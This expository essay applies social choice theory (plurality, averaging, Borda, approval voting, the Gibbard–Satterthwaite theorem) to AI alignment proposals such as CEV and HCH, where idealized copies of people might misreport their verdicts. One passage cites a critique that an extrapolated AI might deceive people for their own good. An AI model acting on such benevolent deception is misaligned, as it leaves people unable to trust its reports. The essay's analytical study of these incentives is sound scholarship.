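# Strategic misreporting by idealized reasoners who know their verdicts will be pooled

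## Idealized copies, pooled verdicts and what counts as misreporting

Some proposals in ethics and in the design of advanced AI base decisions on what people would conclude with more knowledge, more time or better reasoning, rather than on what they say they want today. An *idealized copy* is such a hypothetical version of a real person, whose conclusions are meant to guide action. A proposal that consults the copies of many people also needs a procedure for combining their conclusions into one decision. A copy that understands the procedure may get a result it considers better by submitting something other than what it thinks. Economists and political theorists have long studied this behaviour in ordinary voters, under the names strategic voting, tactical voting and manipulation.

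### Why anyone would consult an idealized copy

People often choose badly by their own standards because they have a fact wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but disappoint him. Fred would ask for box B if he knew the contents, and Yudkowsky sees this as a sense in which he already wants it. Other cases involve more than a missing fact. Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and gives a public-spirited reason, but his real motive is a hatred that he himself does not consider grounds for killing. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as something Fred wants, because Fred would be horrified at the idea if he had less hatred.

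In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more exact description of a person's better judgment. Suppose that a man called Hugh owns a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can break a hard question into parts and put them to the machine. In effect, he consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He called it the best way he knew at the time to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but said it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build Hugh's machine, so Christiano also defined versions in which a real algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. Such a version can be no more capable than the algorithm it uses, and Christiano left open whether it would accurately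 reflect the person's judgment.

Christiano's earlier proposal, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), has a simulated person deliberate in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources and then output a utility function, a numerical scoring of possible outcomes for an AI to maximize. As far as he knew, this was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously end terribly, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

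Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity as a whole, a very powerful AI would do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky added the last condition because people form their views in company, and he did not want the AI to work out what someone would become after making every decision alone in a padded cell. In a later and fuller statement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the idealized people know everything the AI knows, and they can also consider all the arguments and know themselves perfectly.

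Part of CEV's appeal is political. Arbital suggests that people who disagree about what an AI should do might still agree on a question to put to it before anyone knows the answer, just as two scientists with rival figures for the mass of the electron can agree to let the experimental method decide. But someone must then work out what people would want in conditions that have never existed. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI with human aspirations, objects that CEV's only test of correctness is what humanity would want, so applying the test requires solving the whole extrapolation problem.

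### Where pooling enters

HCH, as Christiano defined it, idealizes one person. The definition doesn't specify what to do when the answer from Hugh's endless line of copies differs from the answer his neighbour's copies give. A copy that decides alone has no reason to submit anything except what it thinks, because its answer takes effect, but an incentive to submit something else arises once a second copy shares the decision.

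CEV covers many people from the start, and Yudkowsky gave part of a rule for combining their wishes. The AI acts where extrapolated wishes agree, with strong wishes counting for more than weak ones, and elsewhere it mostly holds back. In Arbital's illustration, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings however long they reflect, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. Holding back is harder when people want incompatible things and one of them has to happen, as when two guests ask for different juices and the host can bring only one. Arbital suggests an informal procedure for combining their wishes. The host looks for a juice both guests like or, failing that, one that the first likes and the second can put up with, and can "flip a coin or something" over who wins.

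Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, groups CEV with other schemes that would take an AI's ethics from the values of a whole society. He argues that all of them depend on three decisions: whose values count, how to find out what those values are, and how to combine them. The designers have to make these decisions themselves, because society has no combined values to defer to until someone has decided how to combine them. Baum covers every way of tampering with such a scheme, including misreporting by the participants and, at the extreme, killing people who hold rival views.

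How a procedure finds out what people value matters as much for misreporting as how it combines the results. In Yudkowsky's text, the AI infers what Fred wants from a model of his mind, not from a ballot. If it did this perfectly, Fred's copy would have no opportunity to make a false statement. HCH, by contrast, answers questions, and its answers can be false.

Views can also be combined by a rule that nobody chose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual method of training language models on human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into one score per response, treating disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. When the annotators really do disagree, this method acts as a voting rule. With unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, it ranks responses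 exactly as the Borda count would, favouring options with broad acceptability over options with a narrower but keener following. Many developers first replace each set of judgments with the majority's choice, which changes the rule to Copeland's, where responses are ranked by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Annotators are ordinary people rather than idealized copies, but in both cases many judgments are reduced to one score.

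### The basic terms

List, in *Social Choice Theory*, describes the field that studies such procedures as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, for example votes, preferences or judgments, into collective outputs. Its vocabulary is easiest to learn on a small case. Suppose that a town has received a bequest and will spend it as the idealized copies of five residents decide. The money will pay for a clinic, a library or a park, and the copies have reached these conclusions:

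| Copies | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | clinic | library | park |
| Two copies | park | library | clinic |
| Ruth's copy | library | clinic | park |

A *verdict* is what a copy concludes should be done; Ruth's copy concludes that the library is best and the park worst. A *report* is what the copy submits, such as a slip of paper with "library" on it. A *profile* is a list of reports, one from each participant, such as clinic, clinic, park, park, library. A *pooling rule* turns any profile into one decision. Suppose the town's rule is that the project with the most slips wins and a tie goes to the cheapest project, the park.

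If all five copies write down their true first choice, the clinic and the park tie with two slips each and the town gets the park, which three of the five consider the worst use of the money. With the same verdicts, a Borda count of the full rankings, giving two points for a first place and one for a second, would choose the library, with six points to the clinic's five and the park's four.

If Ruth's copy writes "clinic", the clinic wins under the town's rule by three slips to two, and the copy prefers the clinic to the park. Writing "clinic" would be a *misreport*, meaning a report that differs from the copy's verdict because the copy thinks the difference improves the outcome. An accidental error would not count, and the motive need not be selfish, since Ruth's copy may care only about what is good for the town. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, defined strategic voting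 in much the same way, as getting an outcome one prefers by misrepresenting one's preferences. Baum calls it arguably undesirable because it involves a dishonest statement.

A participant is *pivotal* when its report changes the outcome, given the other reports. Ruth's copy is pivotal because the other four split two against two. If they had split three to one, its report could not have changed the outcome.

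A rule is *strategy-proof* if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, since a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option to win. The town's rule is not strategy-proof, as the case of Ruth's copy shows. Finding one profile in which nobody can gain by misreporting does not prove that a rule is strategy-proof. Under a Borda count with the verdicts in the table and ties going to the park, no copy can gain by misreporting. If ties go to the clinic instead, either of its two supporters can make it win by moving the library from second place to last, which leaves all three projects tied on five points.

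An *equilibrium* is a profile in which no participant could do better by changing only its own report. The honest profile is not an equilibrium under the town's rule, because Ruth's copy would rather switch. Once it has switched, no other copy can do better by changing its own report, so the new profile is an equilibrium. The profile in which all five copies write "park" is also an equilibrium, because changing one slip can't change the result. Three of the five copies rank the park last, so the fact that a profile is an equilibrium doesn't show that its decision is good.

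### Rankings, scores and honest choices

A *ranking* gives only the order of the options, while a *numerical score* also gives the distances between them. Ruth's copy might score the library 100, the clinic 90 and the park 0, or it might score them 100, 10 and 0. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the second set of scores implies that losing the library to the clinic would be much worse. A copy that submits a ranking can misreport only by changing the order, whereas one that submits scores can also misreport by exaggerating the gaps while keeping the order the same.

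Some strategic behaviour involves no lie. Under approval voting, each participant names as many options as it likes, and the option with the most approvals wins. Endriss's *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* follows the standard definition, under which a ballot is sincere if the voter prefers every approved option to every option left off. Ruth's copy has three sincere ballots: the library alone, the library with the clinic, or all three projects. Suppose the other copies approve only their favourites. If Ruth's copy approves the library alone, the park wins the tie as before. If it also approves the clinic, its ballot is still sincere and the clinic wins, a result it could get under the old rule only by misreporting.

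Endriss proves that this always works with three options. A voter who knows all the other approval ballots never does better with an insincere ballot than with the best sincere one. With four options the guarantee fails. Suppose a voter ranks A over B over C over D, and B and D already have ten approvals each while A and C have nine each. Approving A and C but skipping B produces a four-way tie, which no sincere ballot can produce. If the voter prefers that tie to every outcome available from a sincere ballot, they have a reason to vote insincerely.

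Choosing well among honest ballots still requires knowing how the others will vote, so a rule that removes the need to lie may leave the better-informed participant with its advantage. The line between honest and dishonest reports is also less clear than approval voting suggests, and Endriss concedes that defining a sincere ballot for voting rules in general is far from trivial. The problem is serious for scores, because there is no fact about whether 90 is the honest score for the clinic unless someone has said what the numbers measure.

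### Why idealization may make things worse

The point of consulting Ruth's copy instead of Ruth was to remove mistakes, but removing them can also make strategic misreporting easier. To gain by writing "clinic", the copy had to know the pooling rule, including the tie-break. It also had to know, or guess well, what the other four would write, and see that the library could not win. The real Ruth might have missed any of this and written "library", whereas a copy that knows everything the AI knows may miss none of it. A copy in HCH can ask one further copy what the others will submit and another what to submit in reply. Copies that have grown up farther together will presumably know each other's opinions rather well.

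Knowing more and thinking faster does not guarantee candour. *Position* makes this point in its criticism of CEV, arguing that extrapolation presupposes accuracy and competence but does not entail honesty. Its concern is an AI that deceives people because idealized humanity would approve of some benevolent deception, but an idealized copy could also misreport its own verdict. The town cannot solve this simply by choosing a better voting rule, since Gibbard proved that a deterministic rule with three or more possible outcomes cannot be strategy-proof unless one participant dictates the result.

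Designers' main options are to pick a rule that rewards honesty, read the copies' values instead of asking for them, hide the rule from the copies, or tell the participants everything. Which option looks best depends largely on whether idealized reasoners would want to misreport and how much they would have to know to gain by it, both of which are disputed.

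## Exaggeration when scores are added or averaged

Ruth's copy could help itself only by naming a project that was not its favourite. When the reports are numbers and the pooling rule adds or averages them, a copy can misreport without changing sides, by overstating what it already thinks.

### Three copies and one average

Suppose three idealized copies decide how much a town will spend on flood defences, between 0 and 10 million. Each copy submits a number, and the town spends the average. One copy concludes that the right amount is 2 million, another 3 million, and the third 6 million. Call these amounts the copies' ideals, and assume each copy likes an outcome less the further the outcome is from its ideal on either side. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*.

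Honest reports give an average of 3.67, which is far too low for the copy that wants 6. If it reports 10 while the others stay honest, the average rises to 5. It would prefer to report 13, which would bring the average to 6, but the scale stops at 10.

*Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games*, by LeGrand, Roden and Cytron, is about players of computer games who have to agree on a number. To bring the average as close as possible to its ideal, a participant multiplies that ideal by the number of participants and subtracts the sum of everyone else's reports. It submits the result, or the nearest end of the scale if the result falls outside it.

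The other two copies can do the same calculation. The copy that wants 3 sees that the other reports are 2 and 10, so it would need to submit 9 minus 12, or −3. It reports 0, and the average drops to 4. The copy that wants 2 would now need to submit 6 minus 10, or −4, so it also reports 0. The reports are then 0, 0 and 10, and the town spends 3.33.

These reports form an equilibrium. Two copies think the average of 3.33 is too high but cannot report less than 0, and the copy that wants 6 thinks it is too low but cannot report more than 10. If only one copy goes back to reporting honestly, it moves the average further from the score it wants. For example, if the copy that wants 3 reports 3, the average rises to 4.33.

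A result of 3.33 is not obviously a worse decision than the honest average, since two of the three copies prefer it. But the reports have lost most of their content. Nobody reading 0, 0 and 10 could tell that the first two copies disagree with each other, or that the third wants 6 and not the maximum. Three copies with ideals of 3, 3 and 4, who hardly disagree, would end up submitting the same numbers. This is a serious loss for a scheme meant to find out what people would conclude on reflection, especially if its designer wants to check the conclusions or reuse them for another decision.

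### The general result

The pattern in the example holds for any number of participants with single-peaked preferences. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that average voting always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same outcome, even when some participants' reports carry more weight than others'. Everyone whose ideal lies above the outcome reports the top of the scale, and everyone whose ideal lies below it reports the bottom. Only a participant whose ideal equals the outcome can have a reason to report anything in between.

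Even that participant might not report honestly. In an example from LeGrand and colleagues, three players have ideal outcomes of 25%, 40% and 70%. In equilibrium they report 0%, 20% and 100%, which average 40%, so the second player gets their ideal outcome by reporting 20%.

There can't be two different equilibrium outcomes. If there were, anyone who reports more than the minimum at the higher outcome would have an ideal at least that high, and so would report the maximum at the lower outcome. The average report would therefore be at least as high at the lower outcome as at the higher one, which is impossible.

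Renault and Trannoy also found a short way to calculate the outcome. When all reports count equally, it is the middle value of a list containing the participants' ideals and the points that divide the scale into as many equal parts as there are participants. With three copies whose ideals are 2, 3 and 6, the dividing points are 3.33 and 6.67, so the middle value is 3.33. The copy that wants 6 could have wanted any amount above 3.33 without changing the result. Since the outcome can be calculated from the true ideals, LeGrand and colleagues propose a rule that exaggerates on each participant's behalf, and they report a proof that nobody can gain by reporting a false ideal.

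The proof assumes that participants know one another's ideals. A later paper, *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011), shows that in a large population the outcome settles at the same point even without this knowledge. It also shows that no group can escape the equilibrium by agreeing on different reports, because at least one member would not gain.

The same paper measures how far exaggeration can move the result. If a large group's ideals average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the equilibrium must lie between about 2.9 and 7.1. Exaggeration can therefore move the result by at most about a fifth of the scale, which is a lot for a budget but not enough to produce an extreme decision.

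Distortion arises because participants have unequal room to exaggerate. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, 60% of a large population have ideals spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other 40% all want exactly 4. The average ideal is 2.8. In equilibrium the 40% report 10, everyone else reports 0, and the outcome is 4. Someone who wants 4 can exaggerate upward by six points, whereas someone who wants 1 can exaggerate downward by only one. Renault and Trannoy argue that insisting on honest reporting can rule out useful procedures, and that it may be better to compare the outcomes different rules produce when people behave strategically.

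Some governments use something close to an average vote. French firms must pay a training tax but may choose which schools or programmes receive it, so the final division of the money is a weighted average of the firms' choices. Renault and Trannoy note that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution although they could divide it. The theory predicts this, but firms may also do it to avoid filling in more than one form.

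### Laboratory tests

Experiments give better evidence, because the experimenter assigns each participant an ideal and so knows which reports are false. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, ran the first experiment of this kind, in which participants chose the quantity of a public good by averaging their votes. Later authors disagree about what it showed. According to Renault and Trannoy, it found no strong misrepresentation, and outcomes fell between the honest and strategic predictions. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, cite it as agreeing with their own finding that people vote for the extremes.

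*Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) reports a larger test. Forty-five students at the University of Cyprus voted under a plain average for 80 rounds, in groups of five reshuffled every round. Each student received a position between 1 and 100 and earned 100 points minus the distance between that position and the group's average vote. The students could see one another's positions and votes as they came in, and could change their own votes until time ran out, at a moment they could not predict exactly. Most votes were at one end of the scale or the other. On average, the outcomes were 4.63 points from the equilibrium and 8.45 points from what honest votes would have produced.

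These conditions made exaggeration about as easy as it could be, whereas Puppe and Rollmann made it harder. Their groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects, and for the first five rounds with each set of ideals, participants knew only their own. Among the 60 people who voted under the average rule, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2.3% in the fifth, although nobody had learned the others' ideals. Over the whole experiment, when honesty was not the equilibrium choice, about 6% of votes were honest.

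Participants readily misreported but often failed to find the best misreport. About 36% of votes matched the equilibrium strategy that Puppe and Rollmann considered most natural, and another 13% came close. The share of matching votes fell to 11% with one set of ideals, where that equilibrium required two of the five participants to give everything to a project other than their favourite. A well-informed idealized copy would presumably have no trouble with this calculation. The experiments may therefore understate how closely such copies would follow the theory, if they were willing to misreport at all.

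### Dropping the extreme reports

Francis Galton complained in 1907, in a remark that Louis and colleagues quote, that averaging gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". Since the false reports collect at the ends of the scale, one remedy is to discard the highest and lowest scores before averaging, as some sports do with judges' marks. This works against a single crank, but not when sensible participants on both sides have reason to report extreme scores too.

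Louis and colleagues give an example with five participants whose ideals, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5. Suppose the rule drops the lowest and highest reports and averages the rest. The equilibrium reports are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. Trimming removes one 0 and one 10, but the remaining reports of 0, 0 and 10 are just as extreme, and they average 3.33. Honest reports would have given 3.5.

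Trimming adds many equilibria in which everyone submits the same number, because the rule discards the report of anyone who alone reports a different number. Louis and colleagues set most of these aside by keeping only the equilibria that survive when groups can change their reports together. In those equilibria, participants still submit extreme reports unless the rule trims everything except the middle report, which makes it the median rule.

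The experiment supported this. Another 45 students voted with the top and bottom votes removed, and most votes were still at one end of the scale. The average distance between the outcome and the centre of the scale rose from 15.6 points to 20.3. People with outlying positions moderated their votes a little, but not enough to offset the effect of removing votes.

### Weighting wishes by their strength

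An average of amounts gives no extra weight to people who care more. Some rules try to, and the 2004 CEV paper sketches one. Yudkowsky says there that agreement among people's extrapolated wishes becomes more coherent as more people share it and as they support it "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". In his example, a weak and "muddled" preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong one held by 10%. "Muddled" is his word for wishes that contradict themselves, which further reduces their weight.

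Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a simple one shows the difficulty. Each copy reports a strength from 0 to 10, and the rule ignores muddle and adds up the strengths on each side. If sixty copies favour a proposal at strength 1 and ten oppose it at strength 7, the opponents win by 70 to 60. Adding the strengths assumes that one person's 7 is equal to another's, which is contested.

Now suppose that every copy claims the maximum. The majority has 600 points, the minority has 100, and the proposal passes. Because every vote has the same weight, the rule has become a head count, and the minority has lost the protection that the weighting was meant to give it.

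If all the others report honestly, no single copy in the majority can bring this about. One supporter who claims 10 instead of 1 raises the majority's total only to 69. If two do so, the total rises to 78 and the majority wins. But a copy has reason to claim 10 even without expecting another to do the same, because the claim can never hurt its side and will sometimes help. Honest reporting by every copy is therefore an equilibrium, but no copy has a reason to keep reporting honestly.

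Other parts of the sketch would also invite exaggeration if participants filled in ballots. Muddled opposition counts for less, so a copy would benefit from presenting its philosophy as more settled than it is. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing something about, so a copy that wanted one particular future might claim to dread all the others.

None of this refutes CEV, for two reasons. First, later in the same paper, Yudkowsky demoted the weighting rules to optional arrangements that people might choose to live under, because he had come to think the rules might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design. The rules could return to that design only if they did not get in the way of improving it. His worry had nothing to do with exaggeration. Second, CEV extrapolates wishes rather than collecting ballots, so the arithmetic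 applies only to a scheme that borrows CEV's weights but asks the copies to supply them.

### Rescaling everyone's scores

A designer who does ask for scores might try to remove exaggeration by rescaling each copy's scores so that its favourite option gets 10 and its least favourite gets 0. Claiming enormous stakes then has no effect, because a copy that submits 1,000 and 0 ends up with the same 10 and 0 as one that submits 2 and 1.

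With two options, rescaling succeeds only by discarding how strongly each person supports or opposes them. The sixty mild supporters and the ten strong opponents all receive the same range, so the majority wins by 600 to 100, as it would in a head count, without anyone having to lie.

With three or more options some information about strength survives, in the scores for the options between best and worst, and so does the opportunity to misreport it. Return to the five copies choosing between a clinic, a library and a park, and suppose that these are their honest scores after rescaling:

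| Copies | Clinic | Library | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies that favour the clinic, each | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Two copies that favour the park, each | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Ruth's copy | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 32 | 20 |

The library wins, but if one of the clinic's two supporters lowers its score for the library from 6 to 1, the library's total falls to 27 and the clinic wins with 29. The false ballot still runs from 0 to 10, so rescaling doesn't change it. It also keeps the three projects in their true order, and only someone who knew the copy's real opinion of the library could tell that the ballot was false.

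Ruth's copy can respond by lowering its score for the clinic from 9 to 1. This cuts the clinic's total to 21, and the library wins again with 27. Both copies have now hidden how much they like their second choice, just as the copies choosing a flood budget hid how much they wanted to spend.

Whether a copy should raise or lower its middle score depends on which options it expects to be in close competition. If it supports the clinic and sees the library as the main rival, it should lower the library's score towards 0. If it is more worried that the park will beat the library, it should raise the library's score towards 10. It would have reason to submit its honest score of 6 if it could not tell which contest to expect, or if it objected to misreporting in itself.

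## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves and where it stops

A designer who has seen copies lower the scores of their second choices might ask for rankings instead. A copy could then no longer exaggerate the gaps between options, but it could still move an option up or down the list. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, proved that almost every way of counting rankings leaves some incentive to do this.

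### Three copies and a Borda count

Suppose three idealized copies rank four options under a Borda count, which gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. Two copies conclude that A is best, followed by B, C and D. The third puts B first, followed by A, C and D. If all three report honestly, A wins with eight points to B's seven.

The third copy can prevent this by moving A to the bottom of its list:

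| Reports | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three copies report honestly | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| The third copy reports B, C, D, A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| The other two copies answer with A, C, D, B | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The third copy's misreport makes B win by seven points to six. If the other two respond by misreporting too, C ties with A, and a tie-break in favour of C gives all three copies their third choice. Yet each of the two had a good reason to misreport, because if only one of them had done so, A would have won with six points, against five each for B and C.

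Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, says one reason to want a strategy-proof rule is that when everyone strategizes and some guess wrongly about the others, the winner may not represent the voters' wishes at all. Jean-Charles de Borda, the French mathematician for whom the Borda count is named, reportedly answered such complaints with "My scheme is intended only for honest men!" Shah quotes this reply in his lectures on the subject.

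### The exact statement

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers pooling rules that collect a ranking of the options from each participant and return exactly one winner without using chance. The rule must accept every possible ranking from every participant, and at least three options must be *attainable*, meaning that each wins under some combination of rankings. If such a rule is strategy-proof, it is dictatorial: one fixed participant's highest-ranked attainable option always wins.

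The reverse also holds. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) explain in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that a dictator cannot gain by misreporting and that nobody else's report has any effect.

With only two attainable options, many rules are both strategy-proof and fair to all participants. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a rule that selects A unless some fixed number of people prefer B. Yudkowsky wants preventing something to take less agreement than bringing it about. That requirement could take this form if the AI only had to accept or reject a single proposal.

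Textbooks often state the theorem for rules under which every option on the ballot can win, but a designer cannot escape it by adding a dummy option that never wins, as Weber shows in *Alternatives vs. Outcomes*. If two rankings differ only in where they place the dummy, replacing one with the other cannot change the winner under a strategy-proof rule. If it did, both rankings would still agree on which winner was better, so a participant who held one of them would gain by reporting the other. The rule must therefore ignore the dummy, and the theorem applies to the remaining options.

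Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, traces the conjecture behind the theorem to a 1961 paper by the philosopher Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson, who thought it unlikely that any voting procedure could make strategic voting pointless in every case. They proved something similar, but only for a class of procedures they called majority games. In 1960 the economist William Vickrey had described two conditions that together prevent manipulation, and he conjectured that every rule immune to manipulation must meet them. Gibbard settled both conjectures in 1973 for procedures that do not use chance, and Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

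### A proof

Many shorter proofs have appeared since. The economist Philip Reny published one in 2001 that needs no mathematics beyond careful comparison of lists. It relies on a property called *monotonicity*. Suppose A wins, and participants then change their rankings so that everyone still places A above every option they placed it above before. Under a monotonic rule, A still wins.

Every strategy-proof rule is monotonic. Demuynck (2026), in *Lecture 2*, of a course on economic modelling, proves this by changing one ranking at a time. Suppose that one participant moves from an old ranking to a new one that does not demote A, and X wins instead of A. There are two possibilities:

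- If the old ranking put X above A, a participant who really held the old ranking would gain by reporting the new one.
- If the old ranking put A above X, so does the new one. A participant who really held the new ranking would then gain by reporting the old one.

Either way the rule is not strategy-proof. The Borda count fails this test. B wins when the third copy reports B, C, D, A and the other two report honestly. A wins if the third copy switches to its honest ranking of B, A, C, D, even though nobody has ranked B any lower.

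Monotonicity also implies *unanimity*, meaning that an attainable option wins whenever everyone ranks it first. If A is attainable, it wins at some profile. If every participant at that profile then moves A to the top of their list, nobody has demoted A, so it still wins, and it keeps winning however they rearrange the options below it.

The last step is to find the dictator. Three options are enough to show the method, since more would only lengthen the rankings. All participants start with the ranking A, C, B, so A wins by unanimity. Each participant in turn then raises B one place at a time, first to A, B, C and then to B, A, C. When everyone has done this, B wins.

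At some point, then, A stops winning. This must happen when some participant moves B past A, because until then the participant raising B still ranks A first and has not demoted it. The new winner must be B. Swapping A and B does not change how C compares with either of them, so if C won after the swap, it would also have won before it. The participant who makes this swap is pivotal. The first two rows of the table show the profiles just before and just after the swap, and the other rows show further profiles that identify this participant as a dictator.

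| Row | Participants earlier in the line | Pivotal participant | Participants later in the line | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A |
| 6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

Nobody demotes B from row 2 to row 3, so B still wins in row 3. Row 4 differs from row 3 only in that the pivotal participant swaps A and B, so the winner in row 4 must be A or B. If it were B, B would also win in row 1, since nobody demotes B from row 4 to row 1. But A wins in row 1, so A must win in row 4.

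In row 5 some participants swap B and C, which does not affect A. In row 6 the later participants move A below B, so again only A or B can win. Everyone in row 6 prefers C to B. If B won, it would still win after the pivotal participant moved C to the top, because that participant already ranked B last. But then everyone would rank C first, so C would have to win. Therefore A wins in row 6.

In row 6, every participant except the pivotal one ranks A last, and A still wins. The others cannot rank A any lower, so A wins whenever the pivotal participant ranks it first, whatever the others report.

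The same argument works for B and for C, so each option has a participant who can always secure it. This must be the same participant for all three options, and that participant is the dictator. If one person could always secure A and another could always secure B, both options would have to win when the first person ranked A first and the second ranked B first. The argument fails with only two options, because row 6 needs a third option that everyone prefers to B.

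Gibbard himself took a longer route through Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a complete collective ranking. Arrow required that the collective ranking place one option above another whenever everyone does, and that its order for any two options depend only on how individuals order those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets both conditions.

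*Dictatorship theorems* (Zorin-Kranich 2015) derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem by using a strategy-proof rule to build a collective ranking. The rule's winner is ranked first. That option is then moved to the bottom of everyone's list, and the rule is run again to find second place, and so on. This way of ranking meets Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, who is also a dictator under the original rule. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow 2026) gives a computer-checked derivation of one theorem from the other.

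### Gibbard's theorem for any procedure

Gibbard's 1973 result extends far beyond rankings. He considered every procedure in which participants' actions together determine the outcome, without chance. He called such a procedure a *game form* and the actions *strategies*. A strategy can be a set of scores, or a complete plan for taking part in a debate and several rounds of voting. A strategy is *dominant* for a participant if it serves that person at least as well as any other strategy, whatever everyone else does.

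Gibbard proved that a procedure has a dictator if it has at least three possible outcomes and every participant has a dominant strategy for each way they might rank the outcomes. A dictator can bring about any of the outcomes, whatever the others do.

A two-stage vote shows how a rule without a dictator can reward misreporting. Three copies rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. They first decide between A and B by majority, and then between the winner and C. If they vote honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, which the first copy ranks last. If the first copy instead votes against its favourite, A, at the first stage, B wins and then beats C, so that copy gets its second choice instead of its last. An honest vote is always best in a single majority vote between two options, but not in this combined procedure, which has three possible outcomes.

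The general result follows from the theorem about rankings. If a procedure gave everyone a dominant strategy for every ranking, each participant could tell an agent their ranking, and the agent could play the dominant strategy for it. Nobody would have a reason to lie to their agent, so the agents and the procedure together would form a strategy-proof rule for rankings, which by the theorem must have a dictator. The rule that LeGrand and colleagues designed to exaggerate on each participant's behalf works this way. It avoids dictatorship only because its participants have single-peaked preferences, which rule out many rankings.

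For scores, this means that no formula can give every participant a ballot that is best whatever the others submit, unless it makes one participant a dictator or allows fewer than three outcomes. The extra information that scores carry over rankings does not help. When nothing depends on chance, a participant is choosing between certain outcomes, and only their order of preference determines which ballot is best.

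Gibbard's general theorem shows only that the best strategy will sometimes depend on what other people do. It does not concern lying as such. As Vlek notes, a game form does not specify which strategy is honest, so someone has to add that before "manipulation" has any meaning.

### Approval ballots

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply directly to approval voting. Endriss points out that voters name the options they approve of instead of submitting a ranking, and that a voter with a given ranking has several sincere ballots, whereas the theorem assumes one. Gibbard's more general theorem does cover approval voting with a fixed tie-break. It implies that the best ballot depends on the other ballots, but it does not establish whether the best ballot is ever insincere.

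Endriss used a computer program to check the 65 situations that a fully informed voter can face with four options. An insincere ballot could be best in only one of them, the case described earlier in which approving a first and a third choice produces a four-way tie. With eight options there are 1,447 such exceptions. All of them depend on how the voter feels about ties. Endriss proved that if a fair lottery breaks ties and the voter wants the highest average value, some sincere ballot is at least as good as any insincere one, however many options there are.

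This guarantee requires the voter to know how everyone else has voted. Suppose there is only one other voter, who is equally likely to approve A and B or to approve C and D. Someone who values A at 10, B at 9, C at 8 and D at 0 should approve A and C. A then wins in the first case and C in the second, for an average value of 9. The best sincere ballot, which approves A, B and C, averages only 8.75. A voter who is unsure about the others can therefore have a reason to vote insincerely that a fully informed voter would not have.

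The political scientist Richard Niemi was troubled even by the choice among sincere ballots. He wrote in 1984 that having several of them "almost begs voters to behave strategically". Endriss agrees that choosing strategically among sincere ballots often benefits voters, but sees an advantage in their being able to ignore insincere ones.

### Rules that return several winners

The theorem also assumes a single winner, and Endriss points out that no natural voting rule guarantees one without a tie-break. If two voters disagree about two options, any rule that always picks one winner must favour either a voter or an option. A designer might therefore let the rule return a set of tied winners.

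Whether a misreport pays under such a rule depends on how participants compare sets. A 2000 paper by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz considers optimists, who judge a set by its best option, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. Suppose there are at least three options, each can be the sole winner at some profile, and neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by misreporting. Duggan and Schwartz proved that there is then a participant whose first choice is always among the winners. Endriss calls this participant a weak dictator, or a nominator.

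A weak dictator, or nominator, need not be objectionable. If a rule returns every option that at least one participant ranks first, everyone is a nominator and nobody has special power. An optimist cannot gain by misreporting, because their favourite is already in the set. A pessimist cannot gain either, because a false report can add a bad option or remove the pessimist's own favourite but cannot remove anyone else's choice.

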